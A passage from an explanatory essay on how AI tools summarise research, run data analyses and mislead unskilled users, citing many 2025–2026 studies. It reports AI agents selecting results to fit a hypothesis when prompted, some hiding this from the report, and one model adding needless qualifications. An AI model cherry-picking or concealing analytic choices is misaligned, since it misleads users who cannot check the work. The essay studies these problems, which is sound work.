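In the later study, when a generic was changed to the past tense, psychologists lowered their rating by about half a point more than laypeople did, so the gap between the two groups grew. This gives reason to doubt that Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation, that developers make their models summarise results in the past tense, would do much for the readers who most need help. A layperson can still misread an accurate summary such as "people who walked in the evening slept better" to mean that evening walks work for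 everyone.

ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, asked the same questions, both rated the conclusions as broader and more credible than laypeople did. The researchers also asked which wording would best report a significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its runs, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice and 4% of DeepSeek's runs. Peters and colleagues think that models may overuse generics because they rate them too highly. That is plausible for ChatGPT-5, but a preference in a survey doesn't show how a model writes summaries. Some of the high ratings may also have been right, since the evidence about statins goes far beyond a single study.

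### What current models do

Nobody seems to have directly repeated the 2025 study on models released in 2026, so its percentages shouldn't be quoted as rates for today's tools. Grawitch tried the study's three requests on the study's own paper, using GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same shifts did not reliably appear, but this test covered only one paper and two models. The larger studies of 2026 measure related errors in other tasks, and their results depend heavily on the task.

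Widening was fairly rare when models had to support every claim with an exact quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 3.6% of the quoted claims extended a statement to too many people, and 1.7% to 7.7% made a recommendation sound stronger than it was. These rates are per claim, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee counted whole summaries. Claude Opus 5 made about three quoted claims per answer, so if its errors were spread at random, roughly a fifth of its answers would contain at least one of these two errors, compared with about a tenth for GPT-5.4. That is a reason not to rely on the 2025 advice to choose Claude for summaries. Guidelines are also an easy test in one respect, because they already consist of recommendations, so a model can't wrongly turn a description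 into one.

Some recent models can err in the other direction, by qualifying claims too much. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. Two PhD students who checked its changes against the full papers found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but that most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted almost nothing. No model added such qualifications when asked only to polish the text, but when asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6 Astra added most of those it had added for peer review. In 2025, asking for accuracy had made most models' summaries broader. Revising a paper differs from summarising one, but the contrast suggests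 that the 2025 result may not hold for current models.

Overstatement is still common when models have to relate a paper to the user's own question. *DeepFact* (2026) reports it in long reports from deep-research tools, for instance when a report applies a global trend to one region without evidence. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether research questions had already been studied. The questions came from 40 newly accepted papers that the systems could not have seen. One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered that this had been substantially studied, and cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings and used a much longer history for each person.

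The answers made 43 claims that a cited paper had settled the question or had studied one that differed in only one core part, such as the method or the setting. Of these, 34 were wrong. The share is high partly because the questions were new, so few papers could have come that close. But the systems could recognize most of these errors. When asked separately to check the cited papers, using the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34.

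The check usually distinguished wrong claims from correct ones, whereas many of the instructions to challenge premises described earlier made systems sceptical of both. Zyskind made a larger set of questions by altering ones that published papers had answered. On this set, three of the systems rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. So a second request, asking the system to compare each claim with the paper it cites, would probably remove many overstatements, and users could make that request without knowing the field.

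## How the choices inside an AI analysis decide its result

Users can check an AI summary by having a system compare it with the paper, but a data analysis has no original to compare it with. Someone has to decide what to measure, whom to leave out and which method to use, and often more than one choice is reasonable. If different choices give different results, a report based on a poor choice may look just like one based on a good choice, which is the argument's second premise applied to data.

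### Opposite answers from the same data

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund. One task was to measure how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both were right, because the share price had risen enough for the dollar volume to grow even as fewer shares were traded.

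How to measure volume is an analytic choice, a decision made in getting from data to a result. Here it accounted for about 95% of the variation between the agents' estimates. The agents' choice also depended on the product. Of the 150 agents, all running on Claude models, 60 counted shares. When Gao and Xiao repeated the task with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 counted shares. So a Codex user would almost always have read that trading was shrinking, while most Claude users would have read that it was growing.

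Other choices are harder to see in the answer. Suppose the charity's file had no missing scores, but 100 of the 400 people in the programme left halfway through. The leavers average 51 on the wellbeing scale and the 300 who finished average 63, so the whole group averages

(300 × 63 + 100 × 51) ÷ 400 = 60

The comparison group and everyone who joined the programme both average 60, so an analysis of everyone who joined shows no gain. Limiting the analysis to those who finished gives a gain of 3 points, with a p-value of about 0.009 if the standard deviation is still 15. That figure correctly describes the people who finished, but it is weak evidence that the programme helped them, because people who already felt better may have been more likely to stay. An AI tool could drop everyone who left as "incomplete cases" in one line of code. Five yes-or-no choices of this kind allow 32 different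 analyses.

Human analysts' choices also affect their results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) builds on a 2018 project in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares the teams' reports with AI analyses of the same data. By its scoring, the answer was yes in 76% of the human reports and 86% of the AI ones.

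A much larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), had at least five analysts rework the data behind each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the new analyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Same Data, Different Results*, most still supported the original claim, but researchers with long statistical experience often disagreed too. So even a skilled user can't expect to find the single correct analysis, but they will know that other analyses are possible and have some ability to tell which are reasonable.

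### The arithmetic of selection

Disagreement becomes more dangerous when someone picks the result. Suppose that a programme has no effect, and an analyst runs 20 independent tests of it at the usual threshold of 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that at least one comes out "significant" is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If only a gain counts as a finding, each test has a 2.5% chance of producing a false gain, and the chance of at least one false gain in 20 tests is 1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40.

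Alternative analyses of one dataset are rarely independent, though. They use mostly the same people and answers, so if one finds nothing, the others probably won't either. If all 20 always agreed, the chance of a false alarm would stay at 5%. If the results of every two tests had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 42%. The formula therefore overstates the risk of a false alarm from trying many versions of an analysis, but the risk is still several times 5%.

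An analyst can make a selection without running all 20 tests. Someone who looks at the data and then runs only the test that seems promising has also made a selection, because different data would have suggested a different test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. It can happen to an honest analyst, and to an AI agent that explores a file before choosing a method.

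### What the wording of the request changes

Bertran and colleagues tested how much a request can influence the result. They used three datasets, each with a hypothesis. The first was the red-card data. The second came from a trial in which programmers worked with and without AI tools, and the hypothesis was that the tools made tasks take longer. The third was a series of American election surveys, and the hypothesis was that people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

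The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The prompt fixed the quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card, so the agents couldn't disagree merely because they measured different things. They chose the rest of the analysis, including how to clean the data and which variables to adjust for. Each agent received one of five framings.

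| Framing | What the prompt told the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Carry out a rigorous analysis | 23% |
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Convinced | The hypothesis is true, and a paper depends on this result | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively and lead with the most supportive defensible result | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Do the same by any means, and don't mention it in the report | 57% |

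Another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the audit with instructions to act as a journal reviewer. It read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and looked for faults such as invented results or a missing margin of error. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. Sonnet's own analyses failed least often, perhaps because it was the best analyst of the four or because it was lenient towards its own style of work.

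Bertran and colleagues then compared how often agents concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The gap between the sceptical and the strongly confirmation-seeking framings was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. It is unclear from the paper whether these two figures include the runs that failed the audit. Leaving those runs out narrowed the gaps but did not close them. In the election surveys, even runs that passed the audit produced effects in opposite directions.

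The larger of these gaps came from a prompt that openly told the agent to hunt for a result, which few people would do by accident. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible changed the conclusions much less, and the p-values under those two framings were mostly indistinguishable from those under the neutral one. An honest user who mentions a hope or a doubt therefore faces less risk of a skewed result than the larger gaps suggest.

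The audit is also some evidence against the second premise. The aggressive searches left traces in the record, and a reviewer that read the whole record, including every command and intermediate output, rejected more than half of those searches. But most users will read only the final report.

### When a belief is enough

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a much stronger effect of belief alone. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration changes support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria is linked to body mass index. For each question, they gave 20 agents a paragraph stating one view and another 20 a paragraph stating the opposite view. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not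 tell any of them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

On all four questions, the agents' findings followed their assigned beliefs. In the immigration data, human researchers with opposing views had differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changed with each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents still reported opposing effects, 0.8 points apart.

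Much of the difference came from how an agent measured immigration. Some analyses used the stock, the share of residents born abroad, and these leaned strongly towards the conclusion that immigration reduces welfare support. Others used the flow, which is based on how many people have recently moved in or out, and these leaned the other way. Agents with pro-immigration views used the flow more often. In one case, two agents with opposite views saw nearly identical negative estimates from a simple model. One treated the estimates as a finding, while the other attributed them to differences between countries and adjusted for those differences.

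An adjustment like that is acceptable practice, so the reports were hard to fault. After another agent had repaired any statistical errors, an AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%). Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level statistical training judge 40 of them. Each analysis had three of these reviewers, and at least two of the three accepted it in 31 cases (78%). The human reviewers agreed only modestly, so a different panel might have accepted a different set. They saw a structured summary of the chosen analysis, similar to what a published paper would give, and nothing about the other 99. For choices of this kind, the second premise therefore seems to hold even for expert readers, as long as they see only the final analysis.

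It isn't obvious why belief mattered so much here and so little to Bertran and colleagues' agents. A third experiment on the same immigration question makes the difference harder to explain. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) told Claude Code and Codex each that it was a scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The estimates barely changed. The number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

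The most likely explanation is Miao and colleagues' procedure. They prompted the agent to recall its perspective before every round and required it to pick one model out of 100 at the end. Agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results in the first round, and the gap grew over later rounds. That fits the idea that a belief has little effect on one analysis but that its effect accumulates over a long search, though the paper didn't test the reminders or the forced choice separately. If that idea is right, a long working session is riskier than a single request.

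Alizadeh and colleagues also explicitly instructed Codex and Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Codex's supportive conclusions rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, yet its estimates stayed nearly the same. The change was mainly that it less often stated beforehand what would count as support. Twelve of its 20 plans contained no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in a supportive conclusion. A statistician who read the tables would have noticed that they didn't match the text, but someone who could follow only the text would have had no warning.

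### Choices that checklists and reports leave out

A user who asks the tool to list its choices will probably get an incomplete list, because nobody knows in advance every choice an analysis will involve. Bertran and colleagues used a fixed list of categories to classify their agents' decisions, but a third of the decisions recorded for one model's red-card analyses did not fit any of them.

Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, built a system that identifies decisions by reading the code of many analyses, rather than starting from the fixed list, and groups those that answer the same question. They applied it to 204 of those AI analyses and 19 by the original human teams, and found 317 points at which analysts could choose between options. Of the most frequently used decision points, 60% had no counterpart in the fixed list. One choice missing from the list was to turn off all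 of the software's warnings.

The count of 317 decision points is uncertain, because repeated runs on identical input gave between 281 and 317. Most of the decision points occurred in only a few analyses, and only 17 were both common and seriously contested. Among those the system could assess, the one most closely tied to the final verdict was how the analysis calculated its standard errors. The same players and referees appear in many records, which creates the same problem as in the earlier example of pupils in ten school classes. A user without statistical training is unlikely to ask how the standard errors were calculated.

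Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the report. That rate is uncertain, since it roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. AI reports were no worse than human ones in this respect. From the reports alone, the system could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human analyses.

Alizadeh and colleagues found an omission much like the charity's 99 when they had agents try to reproduce the results of a 2014 paper on immigration and social policy without its code. The survey data used 999,996 to mean that someone had not stated their household income. The 2014 paper's archived code showed how the researchers had handled that value, but neither the paper nor its supplement explained it. The agents had to guess this and three other undocumented choices, and their guesses varied between runs. They usually got the direction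 and significance of the results right, but almost never the exact numbers.

### One report or a hundred

The user's requests, including follow-ups, are therefore among the starting points. The charity's manager would probably never write "find me a significant result", but might well respond to a disappointing first answer by asking whether the programme had worked in any of the 20 neighbourhoods where it runs. If the agent tests each neighbourhood separately and the programme does nothing anywhere, the chance of at least one false gain is the 40% calculated above. The final report may describe one neighbourhood correctly but give a p-value that doesn't account for the other 19 tests.

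AI also makes it easier to check how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. The 2018 red-card project needed 29 teams to compare different analyses of the same data, whereas an agent can run hundreds of versions of an analysis and report them together. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis. It shows whether a result holds under most reasonable choices or depends on one of them.

Miao and colleagues propose a number to go with it, the m-value. Let t be the reported result and T the result of an analysis drawn at random from all those that pass review. Then

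m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

Suppose 1,000 analyses of the charity's data pass review and 20 of them show a gain at least as large as the reported one. The m-value is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so the reported gain is unusually large for this dataset. The m-value measures how unusual the chosen analysis is among analyses of the same data. This differs from a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be under one fixed analysis.

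For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 acceptable analyses for about $100. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. A reader who took one report's margin of error as the full uncertainty would have greatly underestimated that uncertainty, even if the margin had been calculated correctly.

Gao and Xiao did something similar for ten published papers, at $28 to $96 per paper. One agent listed the possible choices, another judged which were valid, a third ran the analyses and a fourth checked the code. For one paper, all 216 alternative analyses gave results in the same direction as the original, which is stronger support than most papers have. For two others, none of the alternatives gave a significant result in the published direction. The choices that mattered most were usually ones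 that the papers hadn't discussed.

Interpreting such a result takes skill, however. For one of the ten papers, 47% of the alternatives supported the published conclusion, but nearly all of those also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to have caused it, so they were probably detecting something else. Deciding which alternatives to include is just as hard. The validating agent rejected 281 of 1,857 options as invalid and marked another 624 as questionable. When a second company's model repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten papers.

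A user can ask "How else could you reasonably have analysed this, and would the answer change?" without knowing any statistics, though judging the alternatives is much harder. But the user must first know that one dataset can support several answers, and a polished report with a single p-value gives an unskilled user no reason to suspect that. Bertran and colleagues want every AI-generated analysis to come with a range of specifications and the exact prompts behind it. If tools did this by default, users would at least see that the answer was in doubt, even if they couldn't settle it.

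Repeated runs reveal only the choices on which the runs differ. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted the same basic kind of trend line, and none used the approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Repetition is even less likely to expose a fault in the data file. If a model treats the 99s in the charity's original data as real values, a hundred runs could all report a gain of about 3.9 points, and the m-value would show that result as entirely typical.

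## Whether unskilled users notice the errors

The charity's manager reads that the programme raised wellbeing by 3.9 points and has nothing to compare the figure with. The argument's third premise is that noticing the fault takes competence that someone like the manager lacks. Researchers can test part of this premise by giving people faulty AI output from outside their field and counting the errors they notice.

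### Marketing staff as reviewers

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming or data science experience. Of 26 marketing and sales professionals in the study, 18 said they analysed data with ChatGPT or a similar tool daily or weekly.

Each participant reviewed eight analyses that Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, had produced from 27 weeks of sales data for an imaginary television company. Participants saw a plain-language description of the method and results, but no code. To encourage careful review, Virk and Liu included a highlighted warning with every task that the AI often made mistakes, required participants to restate the method in their own words, and paid the three best reviewers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

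Even so, participants did not consistently catch any of the flaws. Only one of the ten participants noticed many of them, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI looked for the mix of prices and advertising that would maximise sales, but searched only within the ranges of the past 27 weeks. Nobody raised the possibility of spending more on advertising than ever before, an obvious option for a marketer. Most also accepted an explanation of sudden sales peaks that ignored holidays.

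Participants were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. The charity's analysis is missing a step, because nobody looked up what 99 meant. That makes the error harder for the manager to spot, since a description of the method would not contain a wrong sentence.

Between them, though, they raised many valid points, mostly about technical matters. They also raised some invalid ones. For example, a real estate manager thought the AI should have used more of the data to test its model than to train it, which would usually leave too little for training.

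Virk and Liu then tried to make the AI's decisions easier to see. They recruited 18 more people and divided each description into separate steps. For half of the tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each step. The clearest effect was on whether participants noticed a simple flaw in a pricing task. The task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. In the first survey, 5 of 10 participants noticed this. With separate steps, 8 of 9 did, but with alternatives added, 4 of 9 did, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting.

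These numbers are too small to settle anything. If the layout made no difference, gaps as large as those between 8 of 9 and the other two results would still turn up about one time in seven. The second survey also used new AI responses, so the layout wasn't the only change. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin, often flaws unrelated to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may make people think harder in general, and they treat this as early evidence.

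The study tested the readers, so the age of the model matters less. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice. The participants had it easier than real users in one respect, because Virk and Liu checked every description against the code and corrected it where necessary. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) plants eight defects in an AI's plan and notebook. Three of them can be found only by comparing a claim with the evidence for it.

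A bigger gap is that Virk and Liu had no expert comparison group. Their results show that unskilled users miss many errors, but not that they miss more than skilled users would. Skilled people miss many too. Most of the World Bank applicants who could run a regression overlooked the 99s at first, and the experts in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that grades teaching videos, caught only 44% of the errors planted in its output. Many of the flaws that the marketing staff missed could be spotted without technical knowledge. Virk and Liu think the staff struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. That is plausible, but only a comparison with data scientists could confirm it.

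### Consultants who did better with ChatGPT

A much larger experiment had more hopeful results. In spring 2024, for *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants at BCG data science tasks outside their skill set. Half could use GPT-4 and received brief training in it. The others learned to use Google and programmers' help sites. The results cover the 487 consultants who handed in both assigned tasks. To set a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

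In a task testing statistical understanding, the consultants had to find the errors in an AI's plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, then interpret charts and work out probabilities. Those with ChatGPT scored 12 percentage points below the data scientists, compared with 32 points below for those without it. On error-finding, ChatGPT raised scores by 39 points, give or take about 16, which almost closed a 42-point gap.

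With a chatbot's help, consultants without the skill reviewed a statistical plan nearly as well as specialists who had no such help. This is evidence against a strong version of the third premise. The consultants also seem to have contributed something themselves, because the study's designers chose questions that ChatGPT got wrong on its own, though a wrong answer could still earn part marks.

But the consultants knew they were looking for errors in a written plan. The charity's manager has no warning, and the error is in what a number in the file means. The consultants also did less well when they had to choose the method. In a task that asked how predictable football results are, the ChatGPT group's answers were still 26 points from the data scientists', compared with 43 for the other group.

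Afterwards, all the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, including one about how to handle missing data. Those who had used it did no better overall. Two 90-minute tasks under time pressure are a poor way to learn statistics, so the result is weak evidence about longer use. In their review *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) conclude that handing thinking over to AI can get in the way of learning a skill, but that the risk depends on how people use it.

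The consultants who used ChatGPT in the experiment came to trust it more. Wiles and colleagues asked consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems, four of which it almost always got wrong, such as finding the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. Those who hadn't used ChatGPT gave it roughly a 65% to 75% chance on those four, and those who had used it gave figures 5 to 10 points higher. The users were also more confident about one of the three problems it could solve, so they had become more trusting in general but no better at telling what it could do.

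Six of the paper's eight authors work or used to work for BCG, which advises companies on adopting AI, and one works for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG during the experiment, and OpenAI staff helped design the tasks. However, the researchers registered their plans in advance and published the unflattering results about learning and overconfidence. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, answers an "unequivocal yes" to whether AI can expand what workers can do, then adds that employees may not know enough to check their work.

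### Guessing one's own score

A user who can't find the error might still sense that the result is unreliable and ask someone. That depends on calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and then guess how many they had got right. In the second of their two studies, 245 people used ChatGPT-4o and 207 worked alone, and both groups expected a small payment for an accurate guess.

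| Group | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT improved people's scores a lot but did not change how much they overestimated their performance. People without AI overestimated themselves just as much, so the title of HIIT's news item about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is misleading. In the first study, AI appeared to roughly double the bias, but the 246 participants were compared with people from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

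People's confidence in an answer was also a weak guide to whether it was right. Between one right and one wrong answer by the same person, ChatGPT users were more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 61% for people without AI. Guessing would give 50%. On a scale from 0 to 100, ChatGPT users' average confidence was 86 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong. A manager who was that confident even when wrong would almost never feel doubtful enough to seek advice.

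People may have overrated their own scores because they overrated the tool. Participants in the first study thought ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.7. They had guessed 16.5 before they started, so their trust rose while they used a tool that got about a third of the problems wrong. Fifty-nine percent said they had relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

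Fernandes and colleagues also found that the higher people rated their technical understanding of AI, the more they overestimated their scores. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. People who overrate their reasoning may well overrate their knowledge of AI too.

People don't always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. On average they guessed too low, by 0.9 questions in the group without AI and by 0.5 in the group with ordinary AI help. The differences between the study's five groups could easily be due to chance.

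### The Dunning-Kruger debate

Many people describe the effect of AI on self-assessment as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that the people who do worst at a task overestimate themselves most. Their explanation, which is close to the third premise, was that doing something well takes the same skill as recognising when someone has done it well.

Fernandes and colleagues tested for this pattern with a model of how people judge themselves. If θ is a person's skill, the model's formulas are

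actual share correct = Φ(θ)

guessed share correct = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

where Φ turns a skill score into a percentage, b is a general bias and σ is the noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. When b is above 0 and σ is 1, everyone's guess is too high. When σ is above 1, guesses also move towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate most and strong ones may underestimate.

In the first study's comparison group, which had no AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With these values, someone with a skill of −1 would get 16% right and guess that they got 33%, while someone with a skill of +1 would get 84% right and guess 76%. For the ChatGPT users, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. The person with a skill of −1 would then guess 29% and the person with a skill of +1 would guess 92%, so both would be too confident. This is the basis for the claim that the Dunning-Kruger effect vanishes with AI.

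The pattern is less clear in the raw scores. Among the ChatGPT users, the lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, while the highest-scoring group averaged 16 and guessed 17.7, so the weakest still overestimated most. Some of that gap is a statistical artefact, because people who had bad luck on the test land in the lowest group, and their guesses look too high partly because their scores were unusually low. "Weak" is also hard to define when so many people submitted ChatGPT's answers. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware.

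Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that the Dunning-Kruger label is too coarse because it assumes that people's work reflects their competence. A novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. Koch proposes tracking four things separately: the output, the user's understanding, their opinion of their own ability, and calibration. AI improves the output much more than the understanding, people judge themselves by the output, and calibration stagnates or gets worse.

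The first part of this fits the consultants well, because their work improved but their knowledge didn't. "Stagnates" also fits the table above, but "gets worse" doesn't. Koch's paper is a conceptual synthesis with no new data. It relies heavily on Fernandes and colleagues without discussing how similar the overestimates in their second study were.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, a study of 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found that those who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI's advice. Calling an unskilled user "overconfident" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that they overrate the tool and will accept its errors, or that they overrate their own judgement and may reject its correct answers.

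### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Most AI tools explain their answers, which could in principle give users some of the knowledge they lack. Koch cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure the difference, which they call error verifiability. A reader first judges whether an answer is right from the question and answer alone. Then a reader judges it with the explanation as well. This sorts the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was. The measure is the share of correct judgements with the explanation in each group, averaged over the four groups:

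v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ÷ 4

An example shows why the groups have equal weight. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. After reading the explanations, Anna accepts every answer, while Ben remains critical.

| Answer | First judgement | Number | Anna judges correctly | Ben judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 20 | 16 |
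| Right | Accepted | 70 | 70 | 63 |

Anna is correct 90 times and Ben 85 times, so Anna has the higher plain accuracy even though she never catches an error. On the balanced measure, Anna scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Ben scores (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.74.

Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about 4 judgements out of 152, so it is best read as no effect. These students weren't unskilled users, because they had passed a test in mathematics and could often work out the answer themselves.

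Explanations did help weaker judges. Three small AI models that had to answer without reasoning went from 55% to 85% correct when they saw the explanation. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers picked problems on which about half of such quick judgements would be wrong. Still, an unskilled person might also gain from an explanation, at least in mathematics, where the explanation includes the steps to check. But an explanation of the charity's analysis would contain correct arithmetic and no mention of the codebook.

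For the rest of the study, AI models judged the answers in place of human readers. Among the models being judged, those that gave more right answers tended to score lower on verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Training on people's preferences appeared to contribute. Before this training, the judges correctly rejected 72% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted from one small model, compared with 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training makes all explanations more fluent, including the wrong ones. Another possible explanation is that a better model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions, and the measure only partly adjusts for difficulty.

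New information helped, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem or a fact-check by a stronger model. Rewriting the explanations as numbered steps or in simpler language didn't reliably help, so the 8 of 9 result in the pricing task calls for caution. Making answers sound uncertain when the model's confidence was low also did little, because models are often confident when they are wrong.

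### Better output with less checking

People react to errors they can see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong, and those who saw more errors used it less. A wrong analysis may be less obvious than a wrong diagram, so a user can work with a faulty tool for months without learning to doubt it.

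*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did tasks such as summarising articles with a model that had been fed plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task properly, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

Better output can therefore come with poorer checking, but the net effect may still be good. If e is the share of analyses with a serious fault and d is the share of those faults that the user notices, the share of analyses in which the user accepts a fault is

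e × (1 − d)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an old tool makes a serious error in 20% of analyses and the user notices half of these errors. The user then misses a serious error in 10% of analyses. A newer tool makes a serious error in only 8%, but the user notices just a tenth of them because they are subtler and the user trusts the tool more. The user now misses a serious error in 7.2% of analyses, slightly fewer than before, despite catching a much smaller share of the errors.

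This will often be true of unskilled users, because they catch few faults to begin with. Someone who notices half of the faults would let through twice as many if they stopped noticing any, so a tool that produces less than half as many faults leaves that person accepting fewer per analysis. The total can still rise if they run more analyses. If the newer tool's convenience leads the manager to run 20 analyses a year instead of 10, the expected number of accepted faults rises from 1 to about 1.4.

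The tool's value also depends on who would otherwise have done the work. The consultants with ChatGPT did much better than consultants without it, but on the statistics task they still did worse than the data scientists. A charity that could never afford an analyst may gain from the tool even if its manager can't check the results, but a charity that replaces its analyst with the tool loses someone who might have asked for the codebook.

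## What a user must know to check an AI tool's work

The charity's former analyst would have needed to know only one fact about the survey software to spot the error, but other errors take years of study to recognise. Competence to check is the knowledge and skill needed to find a wrong starting point or a wrong step. It comes in several kinds, and a person can have one without the others.

### Five kinds of competence

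Knowledge of the subject lets a user compare a result with what researchers already know, which is how Lin and Brown caught the divorce error. It probably wouldn't have helped the charity. If a share m of the programme group skipped the question and everyone else averages 60, the false gain is

m × (99 − 60) = 39m

If 10% of the group skips the question, the gain is 3.9 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a believable effect for a wellbeing programme. A gain of 20 points might look suspicious, but more than half of the group would have to skip the question to produce it.

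Subject knowledge is more useful for checking answers about published work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge an AI system's answers to questions about their own papers. One answer described how a team had tested a set of microphones before using it. The scientist found the answer accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main test, and also noted a chronological error. The model's developer noted the missing information but not the chronological error.

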